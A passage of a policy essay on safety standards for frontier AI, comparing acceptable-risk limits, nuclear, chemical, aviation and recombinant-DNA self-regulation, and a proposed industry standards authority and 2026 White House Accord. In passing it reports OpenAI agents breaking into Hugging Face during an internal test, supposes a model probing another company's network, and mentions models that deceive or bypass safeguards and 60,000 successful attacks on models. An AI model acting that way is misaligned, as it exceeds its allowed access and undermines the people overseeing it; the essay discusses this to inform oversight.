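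People might reasonably accept a higher risk from AI if they thought it would cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar choice when they said that society could set a less strict requirement for some systems. They wanted this to be an open political decision about acceptable risk, instead of pretending that the technical evidence proved more than it did.

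A committee of competitors is badly placed to set a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose one of five developers can only keep its annual risk of an irreversible failure to one in 100, while the others can keep theirs to between one in 1,000 and one in a million. Under a consensus rule, the first developer can object to any stricter limit. The others may not resist very hard, since a loose limit wouldn't require anything more of them. The committee could also leave out a number altogether, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

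A committee could follow British regulators, who rely less on fixed numbers, and tell developers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. This works only if a regulator can judge what is practicable. Otherwise, a developer that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from a model might claim that even a short delay is too expensive.

A vague limit can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI developers who disagree about where the danger begins may likewise spend too little on preventing it. This is a reason to publish a numerical limit even if the evidence for it is imperfect. Behrens and Özcan's examples suggest that the number should come from a public authority, and ordinary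 people can help decide how much risk the benefits justify.

### Should developers estimate the total risk?

Collman and colleagues make the sceptics' best case in an article for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its warnings about superintelligence, though they were not speaking for the whole institute. They examined the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in force or in draft by March 2025. The companies have since replaced some of these frameworks.

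Collman and colleagues compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it still can't detect. The frameworks dealt best with risks that developers could already detect. None included an estimate of the risk that would remain after all the safeguards, or a method for estimating it. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because researchers did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is a reason to assume more risk.

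Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk to society, including dangers nobody has identified, and to stop development if that risk exceeds the expected benefit. The request has a precedent, since NASA publishes estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure. They expect that honest figures would show frontier development to be too dangerous to continue, and they think companies avoid producing such figures partly because investors and politicians would react badly.

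The estimate for unknown dangers would matter most. Suppose a developer puts the annual risk from known dangers at one in 10,000 and adds a guess of one in 1,000 for unknown ones. A standard that removed every known danger would reduce the total risk by only about 9%.

SaferAI's framework is a serious attempt to provide much of what the sceptics say is missing. The developer first states a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will not exceed. Experts then describe, step by step, how a model could cause harm and estimate the chance of each step. They use this analysis to choose a test result that signals danger and to set how well safeguards must perform once a model reaches that result.

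For example, suppose experts judge that a model able to do a certain hacking task would, without safeguards, give criminals a 20% chance per year of carrying out a major attack. If the tolerance is 1% per year, the safeguards have to prevent 95% of that risk. If they prevent only 90%, the remaining risk is 2%, and development has to stop until the safeguards improve. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards can't be considered separately.

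SaferAI wants independent experts to look for unknown dangers by exploring a model without a fixed list of risks. They might find, for instance, that a model with no dangerous biological knowledge of its own becomes useful to an attacker who gives it enough documents. SaferAI would have regulators set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until they do, it wants developers to publish their own tolerance and justify any large difference from the tolerances in other industries.

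This approach would let others see and challenge a developer's assumptions. Its weakest part is the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, and that a precise-looking score can hide how uncertain the experts are. Safeguards are also hard to measure against determined attackers. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

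Collman and colleagues are right that a stated guess is better than a hidden one, and SaferAI's method is a reasonable way to produce one. But a guess can't replace a measured failure rate. If experts' estimates of the same risk range from one in a million to one in ten, the average is not a sound basis for going ahead. A cautious regulator would treat the disagreement itself as a reason to refuse permission, at least if the harm would be irreversible.

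### Which objections could better standards meet?

Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems of AI risk management by cause, which helps separate those a standards committee could fix from those it could not. Sometimes people agree on what to do but developers don't do it well, as with ensuring that outside assessors are independent. A detailed standard with proper checks could help. In other cases researchers have no agreed solution. For example, they don't agree on how to make a model permanently forget something dangerous, so a committee that wrote a requirement for this would be guessing.

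| Objection | Could better standards meet it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons come too late | Mostly, if smaller incidents come first | Compulsory reporting of near misses |
| Tests can't show very low failure rates | Not for complex models | Simpler systems or a much better understanding of models |
| Models may behave differently under test | Only in part | A reliable way to detect hidden abilities |
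| Risks add up across developers | No | An authority with power over all of them |
| Damages exceed what a firm can pay | No | Duties and penalties that apply before the harm |
| Competitors may choose a lax limit | No | A public decision on acceptable risk |

A government could deal with the last three by passing a law, and standards would then be useful for the technical detail. The limits of testing and the possibility of hidden behaviour are harder to solve, because a regulator would lack the same evidence that a standards committee lacks. But a regulator, unlike a voluntary standard, can forbid a developer to build or release a system until the evidence exists.

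## Have standards worked in other industries where one failure can kill many people?

Governments can already withhold permission in some older industries. Nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and genetic engineering have all relied partly on insiders to write or apply safety rules, but the government power behind those rules has varied widely. The important questions in each case are who wrote the rules, who checked compliance, what happened to violators, and whether harm decreased.

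### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but US electricity companies realised that another accident at any plant could end the nuclear power industry. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because each company's future depended on how carefully the others ran their reactors.

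INPO works with the industry to write performance objectives that often go beyond what the law requires. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), its board then consisted of 14 utility executives, while outsiders sat only on an advisory council. People living near the plants had no formal role, so INPO fell far short of multi-stakeholder governance.

INPO's inspections are much more demanding than its membership rules. A team of 15 to 20 people visits each nuclear plant about every two years. Some of them work for other utilities, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, examines maintenance and training, and judges whether managers put safety first. It then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety).

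INPO describes this rating as private, for the plant's chief executive. But Rees describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each plant's name and score, so those with poor scores sat among peers whose businesses they were endangering.

A company that ignores INPO can expect a call to its chief executive and then to its board of directors. The last step is suspension, which INPO had never used by 2007. Suspension would make it harder to get insurance, since the industry's collective insurer can read INPO's reports.

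The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) strengthens INPO's peer pressure because it can close a plant. In 1987 it shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its managers to change. Peer pressure worked much better after the shutdown, when the plant was losing money every day. INPO put its case to the company's directors, and the top executives left.

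In the early 1980s, a typical US nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

These are INPO's own figures, and the first measures efficiency more than safety. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies earned more when their reactors ran without interruption. Every US operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

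INPO's inspectors also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the NRC's. In 2002 workers there found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO responded well to this near miss. It sent every US plant a report, told managers to discuss it with their staff, and had its teams check that each plant followed the recommendations.

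Members have to keep INPO's plant reports confidential. That makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but people who live near a plant can't find out its score.

### What peer review missed at Fukushima

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators set up a similar worldwide body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The Tokyo Electric Power Company was a member in March 2011, when a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power, and the cores of three reactors melted.

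The company had prepared the plant for a wave of less than 6 metres. Its own staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. Peer reviewers had concentrated on how well operators ran their plants and paid much less attention to whether the design could survive a rare natural disaster, even though a well-trained crew can do little once the generators flood.

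Japan's regulator had the legal power to intervene, but it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the company, the regulator and the government. Operators had correctly believed that an accident at one company could harm the others, but knowing this didn't protect them. After the accident, Japan shut all its reactors for a time, and Germany decided to close its own for good.

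### Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner?

Trade associations write environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe, according to the researcher Jennifer Nash. The chemical industry fit both descriptions after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's US trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

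Chemical company executives controlled the association and its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but the code didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders but hadn't expelled anyone by the time of the study.

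King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, using government records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

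Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and improved no faster. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that the programme didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period, so the association could have truthfully advertised its members' progress even though non-members were doing at least as well.

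King and Lenox suggest that some careless companies joined because membership made them look careful, and outsiders couldn't easily tell them from the careful ones.

Later researchers tried harder to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members.

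The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

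Both findings could be true. An explosion can wreck a company's own factory and kill its own workers, so managers have a reason to take good advice on preventing one. Routine pollution mostly affects people outside the company. If this difference explains the findings, frontier developers might follow a voluntary code less closely where an accident would mainly hurt the public than where it would hurt them.

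### Did outside auditors help?

In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied to King and Lenox that the industry had since changed the programme, citing a modernised management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to get a certificate from an outside auditor.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

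Certification may have had an effect too small to detect, or companies may have improved before the deadline. But an auditor can only enforce what the code contains, as with ISO/IEC 42001. If a code requires a procedure for reducing waste but sets no limit on emissions, a company can pass its audit and keep polluting. California's new AI auditors will have the same problem unless the standards they apply are demanding.

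### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Governments have far more control over aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the design rules, including the target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and airlines can't carry passengers in a design it hasn't certified. The FAA doesn't have enough specialists to check every part itself. Under a programme that Congress mandated, it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do part of the checking on its behalf.

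Commercial aviation has an excellent safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, puts the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had by then lost one passenger in more than ten years, but a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Pilot training, air traffic control and independent accident investigators contributed to the safety record along with certification.

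The panel was meeting because two new aircraft had crashed within five months. Boeing had given the 737 MAX larger engines, which could make the aircraft unstable in some situations, so it added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally.

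The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the two crashes that followed. In October 2018 the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 counteracted the software more than 20 times before they crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a very similar way, killing 157 people.

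The Lion Air aircraft had almost crashed the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain reported some of the warnings after landing but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't learn that using them had saved the aircraft.

Boeing started with a fairly mild version of MCAS and later made it much more aggressive. The panel that reviewed the FAA's certification asked whether poor communication had kept people from noticing what that change could do. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that those it had knew too little about the software. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA.

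The rules allowed part of this. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and a manufacturer that changes an approved design doesn't have to reassess the parts the change doesn't affect. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it didn't adequately account for interactions among many separate changes. An AI developer could create the same problem by giving an approved model new tools one at a time.

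The committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture" in their report and said that two crashes of a compliant aircraft were evidence of a broken system. The international panel was less critical and thought that even extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is properly involved, as quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*. The panel's view seems fairer to a system that had worked for decades, but it depends on the regulator employing people who can tell when a manufacturer's answer is wrong.

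The FAA was also slow to use its power. After the first crash, it sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying, although its own analysis that December estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA kept it grounded for about 20 months while Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors. Having several independent regulators helped, because one could act while another hesitated.

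### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Nuclear, chemical and aviation companies mostly tightened their rules after people had died or a plant had failed. Molecular biologists acted earlier. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments.

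About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would put off the most dangerous ones.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. Committees at each university checked that researchers complied, and the NIH could withdraw funding from those who didn't. Even so, in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used genetic material that the NIH hadn't yet certified, and the public learned of it only months later. Private companies had no legal duty to follow the guidelines, though many did.

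Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research, but the danger also turned out to be smaller than feared. In one test, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, and the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. The lack of known outbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the rules would have contained a dangerous organism.

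Critics objected that scientists had made the decisions themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they had been making public policy in private. A few lawyers and journalists attended Asilomar, but the public had no representatives there. The organisers also set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, the subjects on which scientists had the least claim to special authority.

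Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave residents a role in regulating recombinant DNA research. When Harvard planned a laboratory for this work in 1976, the city council imposed a moratorium and appointed eight residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, to study the proposal. They questioned scientists on both sides for months. In early 1977 they recommended allowing the work with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council made those safeguards law. The process delayed the research by a few months, although biologists had feared that involving the public would stop it.

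### What did the successes have in common?

Shared exposure gave companies a reason to care about one another's safety, but it can't be enough by itself, because the chemical industry had it too. King and Lenox explain that chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, and a trade association can improve a reputation by advertising as well as by cleaning up factories.

They argue that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in sparing it. INPO's inspectors were informed but hardly outsiders. The NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", supplied the independence. In Boeing's case, the FAA was legally independent but not well enough informed.

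| Industry | Did one failure hurt the other members? | Could inspectors see the work? | Could a government stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Yes | Yes, about every two years | Yes |
| US chemicals under Responsible Care | Yes, through reputation | No outside certification until 2005 | Not for breaking the code |
| Aviation (737 MAX) | Partly | Yes, but FAA staff didn't understand MCAS | Yes, but the FAA waited for a second crash |
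| Recombinant DNA | Yes, through public alarm | Mostly through local committees | Partly, by withdrawing funds |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Partly | In part | In the EU, by withdrawing a model from the market |

INPO also benefited from having few members, who mostly didn't compete because US utilities in 1979 usually served separate regions. It could measure what it wanted to improve, such as emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, whereas Responsible Care set no common numerical targets for companies.

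### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

About a dozen major AI developers have safety frameworks, fewer than the 27 members INPO had in 2007. That is few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room and see one another's scores.

But those chief executives compete for the same customers. A utility engineer who inspected a plant in another state learned little that could hurt the plant's owner, whereas an AI engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival's laboratory might learn its best ideas. INPO members agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they kept sharing safety information after deregulation increased competition. AI developers could make a similar promise, though they would have more to gain by breaking it.

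One AI developer's failures only partly affect the others. Many Americans distrust big technology companies as a group, and a town that bans data centres shuts out careful developers along with careless ones. But a scandal at one company may send its customers to a competitor. An accident as frightening as Three Mile Island might change that, though it would be better not to wait for one.

The AI Act and the Code of Practice give inspectors some access in Europe, and METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. But no organisation sends experienced staff to every AI developer on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, as INPO does with nuclear operators.

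Regulators have even less power to stop a developer. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't prevent the company from training the model elsewhere. In the US, developers don't need anything like a reactor licence, and California's fines of up to $1 million per violation would matter little to a firm worth hundreds of billions. Closing a reactor ends most of the danger, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it for download.

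A voluntary standard for frontier AI would therefore start out closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. A government could change that by giving inspectors a legal right to enter facilities and giving itself the right to halt a project. It could also require results that outsiders can measure, such as how often a model gets past its safeguards. That last step may be the hardest, since a low number of detected failures can also mean that inspectors missed them.

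### What the four cases can't show

None of these industries carried a plausible risk of human extinction. Even the worst fears about recombinant DNA mostly concerned epidemics, which people could have fought with quarantines and medicine.

The best of the records is also too short to demonstrate the level of safety that an existential risk would require. About 100 US reactors have run for some 46 years since Three Mile Island, or 4,600 reactor-years, without another meltdown. By the same reasoning as with a model that passes every test, the 95% upper bound on the annual chance of a meltdown at any one reactor is about

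3 / 4,600 ≈ 1 in 1,500

The true risk may well be below the US limit of one in 10,000, but 46 years of success aren't enough to prove it. A limit for extinction would have to be far lower, and AI developers don't have that many years of experience with anything like their current models.

The nuclear and aviation industries could also learn from failures they survived, as dam builders did after the Teton Dam. To prevent an irreversible failure, regulators would have to act on near misses, like the Lion Air flight that landed safely the day before the crash. Even the next crew didn't know what had happened on that flight.

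## Could an industry-funded standards authority govern frontier AI?

US nuclear operators pay for their own inspectors, who have influence partly because a federal regulator can close a plant. American stockbrokers work under a similar arrangement, which the head of Google DeepMind proposed copying for frontier AI in July 2026. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a version without a federal regulator.

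### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and bonds for customers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by member fees. FINRA writes rules, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes.

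US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. A broker therefore can't avoid FINRA by declining to join, and a firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business.

If FINRA's examiners find that a firm sold risky bonds to pensioners who had asked for safe investments, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a complaint before a panel. After hearing both sides, the panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for giving them misleading information.

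The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject or change them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. A governor counts as public if they have no significant business ties to the industry. The board chooses these governors itself, and investors have no vote. FINRA therefore has a stronger claim to independence than to multi-stakeholder governance.

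Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious fraud. In 2009, a committee of its board found that it had failed to act on repeated warnings about the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, didn't make up for the failure, though its staff had suspected Stanford since the late 1990s.

### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He wants the US to set up a standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA or a similar partnership under federal oversight. AI companies would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive experts and a great deal of computing power.

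The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its developer released it openly. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or attempts to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with the tests related to national security. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the US.

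The body would update its tests perhaps every three months. It would first design them with the developers, but Hassabis wants it to write its own later and keep them secret so that no developer could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. He didn't say who would decide this, or how much risk a model could pose and still pass the tests.

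Thirty days is short for some of these tests. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run is a week-long task, one copy of an AI agent can finish only four in 30 days, so testers would need 750,000 copies working at once. They would more likely settle for fewer runs and a much weaker conclusion.

A review before release also comes too late to prevent accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test inside the company, and a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without planning to release it. Hassabis's proposal encourages developers to maintain strong internal security but doesn't require it.

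The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point for discussion.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models. The government would make that decision itself, whereas under Hassabis's plan a mostly private body would run the tests with government supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for an international forum led by the US.

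In June, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, responded to a new executive order on AI by calling for safety frameworks that "democratic institutions" would develop with "broad stakeholder input", as quoted in Fortune (2026).

### How the plan lost its federal regulator

The White House was interested at first. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Bloomberg report from 17 July that officials were reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

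The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

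Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The article cited unnamed people familiar with the plan.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but turned to this tentatively named authority after a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration. The authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said publicly what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

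None of the three companies appeared to have announced the authority's launch by early December 2026. One news aggregator reported that the authority had started in October, but this is unconfirmed. The authority is best treated as a plan whose details could still change.

### The White House Accord

The administration chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on "super intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

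Each company promises four layers of control. First, it sets internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release. These controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, a team inside the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

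Because the first layer applies during training, the Accord covers some dangers that a review just before release would miss. If an unreleased model started probing another company's network, the internal controls should raise an alarm, the internal team should find out why the model could reach the network, and the auditor should check whether the repair worked. The board committee could refuse to let training continue until the repair worked.

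The Accord doesn't require the committee to do that. The National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't specify what directors must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. It also doesn't set out who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test a model, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. No federal agency supervises the companies, and they face no penalty for breaking the promises, which Trump called "morally binding".

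The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they left open whether the four layers should later become law. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes them as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

On 3 December the White House met the companies to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. It will also aim to hold its board committee's first review by then.

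The auditors may therefore start work a month before the companies finish the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. Each company also appears free to write its own minimum standards, and passing an audit against a weak standard proves little.

The planned standards authority could fill some of these gaps, because it would write common standards and certify auditors. But the companies being audited would fund the organisation that decides who may audit them. California's SB 813 gives that decision to a state agency.

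### The case for letting the industry write the rules

AI companies have the people and computing power to test frontier models. Few governments can match their salaries, but an industry-funded authority might. It could also work faster than a traditional standards committee. An ISO standard takes at least 18 months to develop, while the authority could revise its tests every quarter.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the flexibility of the White House Accord. Governments tend to write detailed rules before they know which ones will be useful, and a technical requirement may be out of date before a legislature can amend it. Under the Accord, companies must show that their controls work but can update them as the models change. They can also choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, which might matter when few people are qualified.

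Voluntary promises may have some legal force too. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, might act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then didn't have one. A court could also use audit records to judge whether an accident resulted from carelessness.

The FTC could enforce some promises more easily than others. It could easily establish that a company never hired an auditor, but would have much more trouble proving that a company's controls weren't "robust", because the Accord doesn't define the word. For a first offence, the FTC usually has to seek an order against the company, and can fine it only if it breaks that order.

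Industry rules might also protect companies from arbitrary treatment by the government. In June, US authorities forced the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the Cato Institute describes the use of export controls against Anthropic's models as a de facto market ban. If the tests were published, developers would at least know in advance what they had to pass. But some critics of Hassabis's plan quoted by TechCentral think the plan would give Washington a smoother way to shut models down. An authority with no link to the government would avoid that danger, but it couldn't use the government's power to stop a reckless developer.

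The argument from speed and expertise is strongest for technical tests, because engineers at AI companies probably know best how to measure whether a model can hack into a bank. The argument is much weaker for deciding how large a chance of disaster is acceptable, which is a value judgement.

### Capture, incumbents and antitrust law

Companies have captured private standards bodies before. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the piping that protects wires in buildings. Manufacturers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390.

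The three companies that founded a standards authority could quietly influence its rules by choosing the chief executive, paying the staff and supplying most of the experts. They might do this without bad intentions, since an engineer who has spent five years building one company's tests is likely to think they are good.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, agrees that developers' expertise should inform the rules but thinks companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write them. It points out that developers have retreated from earlier safety commitments and wants mandatory standards that the government ultimately sets.

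Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs rules and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest in the answer, but rules that apply equally to everyone can still hurt small firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing and security cost every frontier developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 25% for one earning $200 million. Hassabis would exempt the smaller firm until its models crossed the frontier threshold, when it would face the whole cost at once. The large companies could also set the threshold.

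The authority shouldn't set weaker rules for small companies, because a model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. It could instead charge fees in proportion to revenue, let small companies use its testing equipment at low cost, and give them seats on the board. The Cato Institute, which supports the Accord, points out that smaller companies have had no say in rules that may eventually govern them.

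Antitrust law is a further obstacle, especially to a slowdown. Competitors generally can't agree to restrict what they sell, even for a good cause. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. If three AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and none of the companies would risk being overtaken by the other two during the delay. A court might not accept safety as a defence, even if the companies had excellent reasons for the delay.

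Government supervision can make otherwise illegal coordination between competitors legal. In 1975 the Supreme Court decided that stock exchanges could fix their members' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. An AI standards authority under a federal regulator might get similar protection if Congress wrote the law that way. The authority the three companies are planning would have no such regulator.

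A 2004 law reduces the antitrust damages that standards bodies can face. But it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures, and it doesn't protect the companies that take part. The founders could lower their legal risk by publishing tests and letting each company decide for itself when to release a model. The authority would then probably be legal, but it couldn't coordinate the slowdown that Hassabis had in mind.

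### Five problems for the authority's designers

In July, when federal backing for Hassabis's plan still seemed likely, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy analysed it for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen was a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. They thought a body like FINRA could work, but only if its designers first solved five problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

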